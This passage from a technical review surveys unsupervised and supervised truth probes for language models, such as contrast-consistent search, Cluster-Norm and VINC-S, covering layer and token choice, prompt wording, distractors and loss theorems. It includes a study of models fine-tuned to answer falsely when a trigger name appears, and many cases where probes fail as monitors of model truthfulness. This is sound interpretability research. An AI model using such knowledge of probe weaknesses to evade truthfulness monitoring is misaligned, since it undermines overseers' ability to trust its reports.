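Burns and colleagues had already run CCS on every second layer of their six models. Roger noted that GPT-J's middle layers were only very slightly better than its last. So the choice of layer doesn't explain GPT-J's low score of 61.7 percent in the first test, where the prompt ends with the answer. It does explain why CCS is fragile on GPT-J when text follows the answer.

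Burns and colleagues found that, for T5 and UnifiedQA, reading from the middle of the network worked better than reading from the end. They seem to count the encoder as the middle and the decoder as the end. If so, their result is consistent with Roger's finding that the encoder's last layer works best.

UnifiedQA has both an encoder and a decoder, so probes on the two can be compared within one model. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a list of questions and absurd answers, one of which named Abraham Lincoln as president in 1955. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own calibrated answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS fell almost as much on the decoder, from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, but rose on the encoder from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The decoder's activations thus followed the output when the output became less accurate.

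It's less clear that the prefix made the model imitate false answers. Burns and colleagues saw similar behavior with correct answers in the prefix, so the strangeness of the text may have lowered the model's accuracy. The GPT-J results don't show which explanation is right, because the prefix did not lower the accuracy of GPT-J's output. Its CCS score fell only slightly, from 61.7 to 61.2 percent.

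Burns and colleagues also tested an encoder-only model with the answer far from the token they read. The 93.7 percent on Amazon reviews mentioned earlier, for DeBERTa without fine-tuning, came from this test. The template opened with "The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment" (or "negative") and then quoted the whole review, and CCS read the review's last token. A method based on the model's output at that token reached only 71.6 percent. Reading DeBERTa therefore worked in a setting much like the one where reading GPT-J's last layer failed. The comparison is loose, because DeBERTa's template indicated what was relevant in the review before quoting it.

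In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues read the last token at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters. They reported that layer 30 was often a good choice and that other layers often gave similar results. When they inserted a character's opinion into the prompt, the unsupervised probes predicted that opinion at every layer they tried, so choosing a better layer can't make up for a prompt in which something other than truth stands out.

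### The earliest informative layer

The layer where a probe scores highest on its own test data may be the wrong one to use. If the model's outputs on those data are truthful, a probe scores equally well whether its layer represents the truth or the upcoming output. The scores differ only when the output is false, which is when a probe would be useful.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) could observe this difference because they had fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without the name and tested them on prompts with it. Early layers contained little signal. Probes in the middle layers mostly kept giving the right answer, and probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's false output.

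They therefore proposed taking the earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best one. A layer *l* counts as informative if

AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC<sub>max</sub> − 0.5)

where both values come from validation data of the same kind as the training data, and AUROC<sub>max</sub> is the highest value at any layer. The rule selects the lowest-numbered informative layer. If there is none, it falls back on the middle layer. This happens only when every layer scores below 0.5, since otherwise the best layer always meets its own condition.

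Results from Sadeghi and Becker can serve as an example. They probed answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, at ten depths in three current models. Each text contained a question and one answer, and they read its last token. The table gives the AUROC of the best labeled direction at each depth:

| Depth | Layer (Llama and Qwen, of 32) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Layer (Gemma, of 48) | Gemma 3 12B |
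|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 4 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 6 | 0.821 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 12 | 0.894 |
| 31% | 10 | 0.946 | 0.932 | 15 | 0.927 |
| 37.5% | 12 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 18 | 0.947 |
| 44% | 14 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 21 | 0.968 |
| 50% | 16 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 24 | 0.971 |
| 56% | 18 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 27 | 0.964 |
| 62.5% | 20 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 30 | 0.959 |
| 75% | 24 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 36 | 0.953 |
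| 87.5% | 28 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 42 | 0.949 |

Llama's best AUROC is 0.960, which is 0.460 above chance. Since 95 percent of 0.460 is 0.437, a layer needs an AUROC of at least 0.937. Layer 8 reaches only 0.931 and layer 10 reaches 0.946, so the rule selects layer 10. This layer is earlier than the best one, and its AUROC is 0.014 lower. For Qwen, the threshold is 0.943, and the rule selects layer 14.

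The rule needs labels, as does any method that chooses a layer by accuracy, and it can select a layer that is too early. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained supervised probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, reading the final period of each statement. On plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, so the rule would select a layer around there. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes ranked false statements above true ones from layer 4 to layer 10, with an AUROC of about 0.

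Poulis and colleagues traced the reversal to two directions, one that flips when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. At layer 7 the flipping direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the stable one about 10 percent. At layer 12 they were about equal, and in later layers the stable one explained more. Including negated statements in the validation data would show whether the chosen layer is too early.

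The right layer to read also depends on the task. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list belong to a country, true and false statements became separable in much later layers than for simple facts. A layer chosen using simple facts may come before the model has computed the answer to a harder question.

### How much the layer matters in current models

For labeled probes, the exact layer matters little after about the first three-eighths of the network. Beyond that point, Sadeghi and Becker's AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers for each model, both for truthfulness and for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews. The table does show a decline in the late layers, but only of 0.02 to 0.03.

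*DePass* (2025), a study of how to attribute a model's output to its parts, trained a probe on the final token at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy rose with depth, often passing 90 percent in the middle-to-late layers, and the paper reported no late decline. Both studies tested their probes on the same kind of text used for training, so they couldn't detect the failure that worried Mallen and colleagues, in which a late layer starts to track a false output.

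Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They scored layers by how well a probe trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked on others, such as logic or facts about fictional worlds. Intermediate layers did best in all the Llama and Qwen models they tested, and they chose layer 33 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. The best layer was the same before and after chat training, but scores fell more sharply in the late layers of models without chat training.

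We would expect this if training only on next-token prediction makes the last layers a poor source of information about truth. GPT-J also had no chat training, so late-layer results from chat models probably overstate how well probes would work on the late layers of models like GPT-J.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a layer. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each layer and averaged the scores. This gave the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of the 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. Learning weights for the layers added little, because the differences between layers mostly repeated information already in the average. These probes read the model before it writes an answer, so they only predict whether the answer will be right. The average also includes the late layers that may follow a false output.

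### Which token to read

Most studies of autoregressive models read the last token. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives the usual reason, that only the last position can attend to all the others. But the model won't necessarily represent a judgment about the whole statement there.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) calls relying on the last token a flawed assumption. In "Boston is in the US.", a probe at the period works only if the model has carried its judgment forward from the token where the claim formed. The paper recommends reading that earlier token instead and having the probing method search for it, since its position isn't known in advance. Probes trained on last tokens also confidently classified words such as "the" and "city" that came before the sentence had claimed anything.

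Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much the position matters when a model writes freely. They let four models answer questions in their own words, marked each response right or wrong, and trained labeled probes to predict the mark. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford", the part whose replacement would change whether the response is correct. Another language model located these tokens in each response. The researchers chose the best layer separately for each position, with these AUROC results for two of the models:

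| Token read | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: Winobias | Mistral 7B: Math | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: Winobias | Llama 3 8B: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
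| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Probing the exact answer scored highest in every column, beating the last token by 0.02 to 0.18. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again more modestly near the end. Probing the token just after the exact answer worked about as well, so a probe does not have to read the exact answer token itself. The choice of token mattered more in these tests than the choice among middle and late layers did in Sadeghi and Becker's.

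The advantage may be smaller when the text is short. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* studied long responses, in which several sentences may separate the answer from the end. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested the final token of the answer, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer in 12 Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It found the same trends at all three positions, though the probes may not have been equally accurate.

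Averaging over tokens avoids having to locate the answer. Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with the average over all tokens of the answer, and fitted a new direction to the averages. For truthfulness, averaging lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016, and the drop was statistically significant in two of the three models. For sentiment, averaging seemed to help slightly, perhaps because a review expresses its sentiment throughout, but the gains were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

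Sadeghi and Becker also used the direction fitted at the last token to score every token, and took the highest score. This lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.05 to 0.10. A direction fitted at one position therefore works less well at others, and a probe meant to monitor every token probably needs training on every token.

Ying and colleagues compared probes trained on the last token, on the average and on all tokens separately, and chose the average for Llama 3.3 70B. But they tested all three kinds of probe on averaged activations, which favors the probe trained on averages. Their result is therefore weak evidence against reading the last token, and the differences that Sadeghi and Becker found are small.

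In a standard contrast pair, the last token is the exact answer. CCS as published therefore reads the position that did best for Orgad and colleagues, so a poor choice of token can explain GPT-J's low score only if something came after the answer, such as the stray end-of-text token in the first public code. Chat models have a similar problem because their standard format ends each turn with a marker. An experimenter who reads the last token of the formatted text reads that marker instead of the answer.

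## How the wording of the prompt changes what the probe finds

Rewording a question can change a language model's output even when the right answer stays the same. A probe that reads the model's judgment of the question should depend less on the wording than the output does. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS cut prompt sensitivity in half.

They used about nine templates for each dataset and measured accuracy under each one. The table shows the standard deviation of those accuracies in percentage points, averaged over the ten datasets:

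| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| T5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| T0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Without T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets, the average spread was 6.1 points for the models' own answers and 3.2 for CCS.

GPT-J has the smallest CCS spread of the six models, but its CCS accuracy is only 61.7 percent, and a probe with accuracy near chance can easily have a small spread. A probe that guessed at random on 400 questions would have a spread of about 1.5 points if the experimenter picked the better sign for each template.

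The spread also doesn't show whether the probe gives the same answers under different templates. If the probe is 62 percent accurate under each of two templates, its answers may match on as few as 24 percent of the questions, if it gets no question wrong under both. At UnifiedQA's 82 percent, they must match on at least 64 percent. The share of questions with matching answers would better measure whether the probe reads something that stays the same when the wording changes.

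Part of the reduction probably comes from how the probe was trained. Burns and colleagues fitted one CCS probe to all of a dataset's templates together, after subtracting each template's average activation. This evens out some differences between templates regardless of what the probe has found.

### Prompts that make the output wrong

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with the list of absurd answers described earlier. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output by 9.5 points, but no other model's output lost more than 3. GPT-J's output improved from 56.0 to 59.2 percent. On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points, while the output lost only 0.8. The evidence that CCS withstands misleading prompts therefore comes almost entirely from UnifiedQA's encoder.

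When the prompt for a film review didn't include the list, UnifiedQA's two most probable next tokens were "positive" and "negative". With the list, most of the probable tokens were unrelated to sentiment, and many were numbers, like several of the absurd answers in the list. Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false text. But a model that answers a question about a film with a number has stopped classifying sentiment, which is different from choosing the wrong sentiment.

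Putting wrong examples in the prompt may be a weak way to mislead a model. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that worked examples generally made truth probes more accurate, and that on exam questions it hardly mattered whether all the examples were correct.

A follow-up project in 2023 used four stronger prompts. Two asked for the incorrect answer, either before or after the original prompt. The other two began by naming either the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers trained CCS on normal prompts and tested it on the altered ones.

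When the prompt began with the request for the incorrect answer, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 85 to 27 percent, while the accuracy of the CCS probe fell only from 81 to 80 percent. The probe and the output disagreed on 70 percent of the questions, and the probe was right in 86 percent of those cases. On normal prompts they disagreed on 24 percent of the questions, and the probe was right in only 51 percent of those cases. So a disagreement was a useful sign that the output was wrong only when the prompt had made the output unreliable.

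The other models were less robust. In most cases, CCS became less accurate when the model's output did, though its accuracy fell by less. When the prompt to DeBERTa began by naming the wrong answer, the accuracy of every method, including the supervised probe, fell below 31 percent.

GPT-J's accuracy started at 52.4 percent and hardly changed under any of the four prompts, so the researchers left it out of their analysis. This test requires a model that answers well at first and badly after the prompt changes. GPT-J never answered well, so the UnifiedQA result provides no evidence about autoregressive models.

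### Two theorems about the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss itself doesn't favor truth over any other yes-no property of the questions. Burns and colleagues had expected the loss to single out truth, in which case CCS should withstand changes in wording.

Take any such property, for example whether a question contains the letter "z". Their first theorem states that some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question according to that property. To prove it, let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. Substituting these into the two losses and the averaged answer gives:

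- consistency loss = (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0
- confidence loss = (the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
- averaged answer = (*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*)))/2 = *h*

Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. A probe that answers "Yes" whenever the question contains a "z" has the same loss as one that answers every question correctly.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because its sigmoid function only approaches them. The second theorem covers this case. Any probe, however imperfect, can be changed to give exactly the answers on any list, with the same loss, by replacing both of its outputs *p* with 1 − *p* wherever its answer differs from the list.

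For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 before the change and (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 after it. The theorem uses the symmetric confidence loss, which is the square of the smallest distance between either output and 0 or 1. This distance is 0.1 in both cases, so the confidence loss also stays at 0.01.

Both theorems treat a probe as a function that can assign any output to any question. A linear probe is far more limited, because it can follow a property only if the activations contain a suitable direction. If no direction tracks the letter "z", no linear probe can base its answers on that letter. Farquhar and colleagues noted that they had proved only that such probes exist, not that training finds them or that they can be linear.

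The probe that training finds then depends on what stands out in the activations, and therefore on the model, the prompt and the optimizer. Truth may stand out most, but the consistency condition gives no reason to expect this. In practice the condition seems to matter little. CCS agreed with the top principal component, which ignores consistency, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

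### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested how changing the prompt affects what the probes find. They compared the autoregressive model Chinchilla with T5-11B and the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, probing the encoder in both T5 models. Besides CCS, they tested CRC and k-means, which sorts the differences between the members of each pair into two clusters. They ran every method from 50 random starts and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

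The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair got the same word. In the second experiment, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after the review gave Alice's opinion, chosen at random to be positive or negative, and the prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

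In the third experiment, the prompt only implied an opinion. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options, and the prompt contained three worked examples answered by Alice. She chose correctly except when the topic was a company. According to the prompt, she avoided that answer because she opposed capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers set the probe's sign using only the other half, so a probe that followed Alice would score below 50 percent on the company texts.

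| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random last word, film reviews | CRC and k-means found the word, as did many CCS runs; accuracy on sentiment fell to chance | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but some CCS runs found the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | All three methods predicted Alice's opinion | Similar | Similar for CRC and k-means after several repetitions; CCS mixed |
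| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice on companies; CRC and k-means mostly did not | CCS mainly separated companies from other topics | High accuracy throughout |

The results depended on the task as well as the model. When random words were added to the topic-choice prompts, CRC and k-means on Chinchilla still found the right answer, because it was more prominent than the random word. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. On the same task, all the unsupervised methods were near chance on T5-11B, although a supervised probe could solve it.

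CCS was thus no less sensitive to the prompt's wording on the autoregressive model, Chinchilla, than on the encoders, and in the third experiment its predictions followed Alice's bias only on Chinchilla. But Chinchilla is also more than six times as large as the T5 models, and a larger model may represent a character's bias more clearly.

One weakness of the two experiments with Alice is that a probe that followed her may have judged the text correctly. If everyone copies Alice's answers, someone finishing the sentence "I think it is" would presumably copy them too. In the third experiment, the prompt ended with a sentence about which choice Alice makes, so the version with the biased choice is arguably the true one.

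Farquhar and colleagues think the underlying difficulty is distinguishing a model's own beliefs from those it represents other people as holding. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs are as consistent as knowledge, so adding more consistency conditions to the loss might not separate them from the model's own.

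They also pointed out that the probe in the second experiment may have detected whether the final answer repeated the word Alice had used, rather than tracking an opinion.

### Why the random word does not cancel

Contrast pairs should reduce the effect of such distractions. As Burns and colleagues argued, the two copies are almost identical except that one is true and the other false. "Banana" appears in both, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove it.

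Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explained how the word can survive. A model may represent the combination of two features along a direction of its own, separate from the directions for each feature. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation depends on the answer and the last word together:

| Answer in the copy | Prompt ends in "Banana" | Prompt ends in "Shed" |
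|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 1 | −1 |
| "negative" | −1 | 1 |

Half of the prompts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so this coordinate averages zero over the "positive" copies and over the "negative" ones. CCS subtracts those averages, which leaves the coordinate unchanged. The difference between a prompt's two copies is 2 for every "Banana" prompt and −2 for every "Shed" prompt. A probe on this coordinate is confident and consistent, but it sorts the reviews by their last word.

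A coordinate for truth has the same form. If we replace the column headings with "positive review" and "negative review", the table shows a coordinate that is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. CCS can't distinguish the two tables, so it favors whichever coordinate varies more.

Researchers can use labels to make this distinction. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) built a supervised version of the contrast pair in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small autoregressive models answer trivia questions, added "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. The training data contained equal numbers of all four combinations: right and wrong answers, each followed by "True" or "False".

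With this balance, neither the added word nor any feature of the answer, such as its length, predicts the label better than chance, so the probe has to combine the added word with the answer's correctness. A random word like "Banana" would do no harm, because its combination with "True" or "False" wouldn't match the labels.

A conventional probe that read the end of the answer did better on the trivia questions for two of the three models, but the balanced probe did better in five of six comparisons on two unfamiliar sets of questions. For Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC on one of these unfamiliar sets was 0.74 with the balanced labels and 0.65 with the conventional ones. The two probes also read different tokens, so the balanced labels may not explain the whole difference.

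### Cluster-Norm

Cluster-Norm tries to remove distractions without labels. Laurito and colleagues changed only the step before the probe is fitted:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. One copy is true and the other false, so the direction that represents truth should cancel out in the average, while anything the copies share remains.
2. Sort the averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
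3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "positive" copies from each "positive" copy, do the same for the "negative" copies, and rescale both sets.
4. Fit CCS or CRC to the results as usual.

In the example above, the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" copy has the value 1 and every "negative" copy has −1, so subtracting each group's average from its copies reduces the coordinate to zero. The coordinate for truth still varies because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

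Laurito and colleagues tested this on the autoregressive model Mistral 7B, reading layer 24 of 32. For the last three rows of the table they used CommonClaim, a collection of claims that often play on misconceptions. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over 50 probes:

| Prompt | Supervised | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | CRC | CRC with Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random last word | 94 | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
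| Film reviews, Alice's stated opinion | 85 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| CommonClaim, plain template | 81 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| CommonClaim, told to be literal | 81 | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 |
| CommonClaim, told the answers are a careful professor's | 81 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 |

The method recovered more than half of the accuracy that CCS had lost because of the random word, measured against the supervised probe. It also helped CCS in the test with Alice's opinion but barely changed CRC's results in that test. Five other autoregressive models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, showed broadly similar gains with random words and smaller ones with Alice's opinion. On Phi-2, the method lowered accuracy in the Alice test.

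The first step assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. But the average still contains information about the review, which is positive or negative. If the averages formed clusters by sentiment, every "positive" copy in one cluster would be true, and the third step would remove the information about truth along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues wrote that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more study.

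Cluster-Norm also can't remove a distraction that differs between the two copies, such as the contrast between good and bad news in COPA. Averaging the two copies would cancel this distraction, just as it cancels truth, so the clusters wouldn't separate it.

### Following Alice in smaller models

Alice's opinion also misled the original CCS less easily in these models than in Chinchilla. When the prompt included her opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted the opinion. On the other models, the opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

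When the prompt implied Alice's opinion, the result from Chinchilla did not recur on any of the three models tested. Most CCS probes on Mistral chose the right topic even for texts about companies, and none consistently followed Alice's opinion. CRC reached 100 percent accuracy on texts about companies with the biased prompt.

The models' outputs did follow Alice. On texts about companies, the biased examples lowered output accuracy from 96 to 39 percent for Mistral, from 97 to 17 percent for Llama 3 8B, and from 98 to 39 percent for Phi-2. For Mistral at least, an unsupervised probe therefore gave the right answer on an autoregressive model whose output was mostly wrong, which the tests on GPT-J could not have shown.

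Laurito and colleagues suggested that model size explains the difference from Chinchilla. In Mistral, the most prominent feature was the right choice, not Alice's bias. If larger models represent such a bias more clearly, the probes would become less reliable as models grow. But two models, which also come from different families, are too few to establish this trend.

### Instructions in the template

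Real prompts rarely contain random words or invented experts, but they often contain instructions. In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues left out these distractions and asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false, using three templates. The first contained only the question, the answer and the request. The second began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The third attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith and introduced the professor's responses.

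The unsupervised probes, especially CRC and k-means, did poorly with the plain template and better with the other two. Farquhar and colleagues argued that if the methods detected truth, an instruction to be literal shouldn't matter. The pattern was less consistent on the T5 models, and accuracy on T5-11B mostly stayed at chance.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral. On TruthfulQA, the probes' results varied too much to support a conclusion, and they considered many of the dataset's questions ambiguous. On CommonClaim, shown in the last three rows of the table above, the instruction raised CRC accuracy from 66 to 79 percent and CCS accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. Naming the professor added 3 points for CCS and nothing for CRC.

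The supervised probe reached 81 percent with all three templates, so the instruction didn't add information about the right answer that a linear probe could use. It seems to have made the information already there more prominent, which helps only the methods that look for prominent features. Cluster-Norm made no difference here because there was no distraction to remove.

Mistral's own answers were 72 percent accurate with the plain template, 71 percent with the instruction, and 65 percent with the professor prompt, so the gain in the probes can't come from copying a more accurate output.

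A possible explanation is that the instruction makes the model evaluate the claim more fully while reading it, which Burns and colleagues listed as a condition for CCS to work. If so, sensitivity to the instruction doesn't show that the probe has missed the truth. But it is still a practical problem, because the experimenter needs labels to choose the template with the highest accuracy.

Even supervised probes find different directions depending on whether the prompt contains an instruction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements alone and on the same statements with an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. When probes trained without the instruction were tested with it, their accuracy varied widely from layer to layer, though probes for arithmetic were more robust.

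Changing the wording of the instruction mattered far less. Probes trained with different instructions had closely aligned directions. A probe trained on bare statements is therefore likely to make errors on prompts with instructions, but avoiding those errors doesn't require collecting every phrasing of the instruction.

### Typos, word order and translation

A probe can fail on reworded text because the direction it learned no longer fits, or because the model no longer separates true from false statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested for the second problem by training new probes on each altered version of the text. The study used ten autoregressive models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and four datasets, including TruthfulQA and True-False, which contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals.

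Researchers altered statements by adding one to five typos, adding stray punctuation, rearranging them into Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They also measured each version's perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the original True-False statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96. With typos, punctuation and changed word order, the AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity.

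Translating the statements made true and false ones harder to separate, even though perplexity barely changed, while negating them had no effect. But the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain statements ranked false negated statements above true ones in some early layers. Negation thus seems to change the direction a probe needs without making true and false statements harder to separate.

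Haller and colleagues summarized each model by the slope of AUROC against perplexity, where a more negative number means a faster decline. They compared probes with P(True), a method that shows the model six examples, asks whether a statement is correct, and reads the probability of its answer. The slopes on True-False were:

| Model | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.08 |
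| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.70 |

Comparisons between models are rough, because a method that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose and will look robust. Haller and colleagues left the 1-billion-parameter Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. The two columns within a row are easier to compare, since both methods were applied to the same texts.

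For the 3B and 8B Llama models, the probe was steadier than the output, in line with the original claim for CCS. For the 70B model, the output was much steadier than the probe on all four datasets. So the advantage of probes over outputs that Burns and colleagues measured across templates may not extend to typos and odd word order in larger models.

The slopes probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge a statement, and few people write in Yoda's word order. Haller and colleagues chose these changes to make the text unlike the training data, and called them artificial. They did not test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but differ enough from the training data.

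## Attempts to repair contrast-consistent search for autoregressive models

Burns and colleagues did not know why CCS worked less consistently on autoregressive models. In a 2023 workshop paper, Bashkansky and colleagues investigated which factors contribute to the poor performance. They replicated earlier work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen and improved the performance of CCS on autoregressive models.

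They also studied the effect of multi-shot context, where several solved examples precede the question. GPT-J was trained only to continue text, and a single question may not make clear what kind of text comes next. Solved examples show the task and the expected form of the answer, so they could plausibly help the model judge the answer while reading it.

Bashkansky and colleagues also added early-exit baselines to the original experiments, following work by Halawi and colleagues. An early exit converts the activation at a middle layer directly into scores for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the model's answer partway through the network without a probe. If the early exit is as accurate as CCS, CCS beats the model's final output only because it reads an earlier layer, and the consistency condition does not improve accuracy.

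### How much the loss matters

Most other attempts at repair changed the training objective. This may not help much, because CRC did nearly as well as CCS in the first test despite having no consistency loss.

Fry and colleagues designed a new loss around two vectors for each pair, the midpoint between the two activations and the displacement from one to the other. Roughly, the loss is low for directions that line up with the displacements and are at right angles to the midpoints. Probes trained this way behaved very much like CCS probes. Other losses gave comparable accuracy with directions that were not very similar to those of CCS. Fry and colleagues concluded that the exact loss isn't essential and that the success of CCS comes from its paired data. Their losses contain a setting that they had to choose using labels.

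A short calculation shows why CRC can do without a consistency loss. Take any direction *w*, and let *A* be the score of the "Yes" copy along it and *B* the score of the "No" copy. CRC chooses the direction along which *A* − *B* varies most, and for any two quantities

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The first two terms are large when the scores are spread far from their average, which resembles the confidence loss. The covariance is negative when *A* tends to be high where *B* is low, so the last term rewards directions that give the two copies opposite scores. This resembles the consistency loss. The table works this out for three invented directions and four questions:

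| What the direction tracks | "Yes" scores | "No" scores | Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) | −2Cov(*A*, *B*) | Var(*A* − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Something both copies share | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Something large and unrelated | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

CRC correctly ignores the shared property. But it ranks the third direction above truth because the scores there are twice as large, even though they are not consistent at all.

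### VINC-S

Belrose and Mallen were also on a team that began a follow-up to CCS in spring 2023, hoping to make it more robust. The team complained that CCS's accuracy varied greatly between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe could take many trials. EleutherAI published the result in 2024 as VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

VINC-S starts from CRC and the identity above, and gives each part its own weight. It also requires several wordings of every statement, such as "Cats are mammals" and "A cat is a kind of mammal". The objective rewards a direction for four things:

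- Variance: the scores differ widely from one statement to another, after averaging over the wordings of each.
- Invariance: different wordings of the same statement get nearly the same score.
- Negative covariance: when a statement scores high, its negation scores low.
- Supervision: the average true statement and the average false one are far apart, on whatever examples have trusted labels. This term is optional.

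Each of these can be written as *w*<sup>T</sup>*Mw*, where *M* is a matrix computed from the activations. For example, the variance of the scores along *w* is *w*<sup>T</sup>*Cw*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations. The weighted sum of the four terms therefore has the same form:

*w*<sup>T</sup>(α*M*<sub>var</sub> + β*M*<sub>inv</sub> + γ*M*<sub>neg</sub> + σ*M*<sub>sup</sub>)*w* = *w*<sup>T</sup>*Mw*

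The length of *w* has to be fixed at 1, since otherwise a longer *w* could raise the total without limit. The standard way to maximize under such a condition is to set the derivative of *w*<sup>T</sup>*Mw* − λ(*w*<sup>T</sup>*w* − 1) to zero. This gives 2*Mw* − 2λ*w* = 0, or

*Mw* = λ*w*

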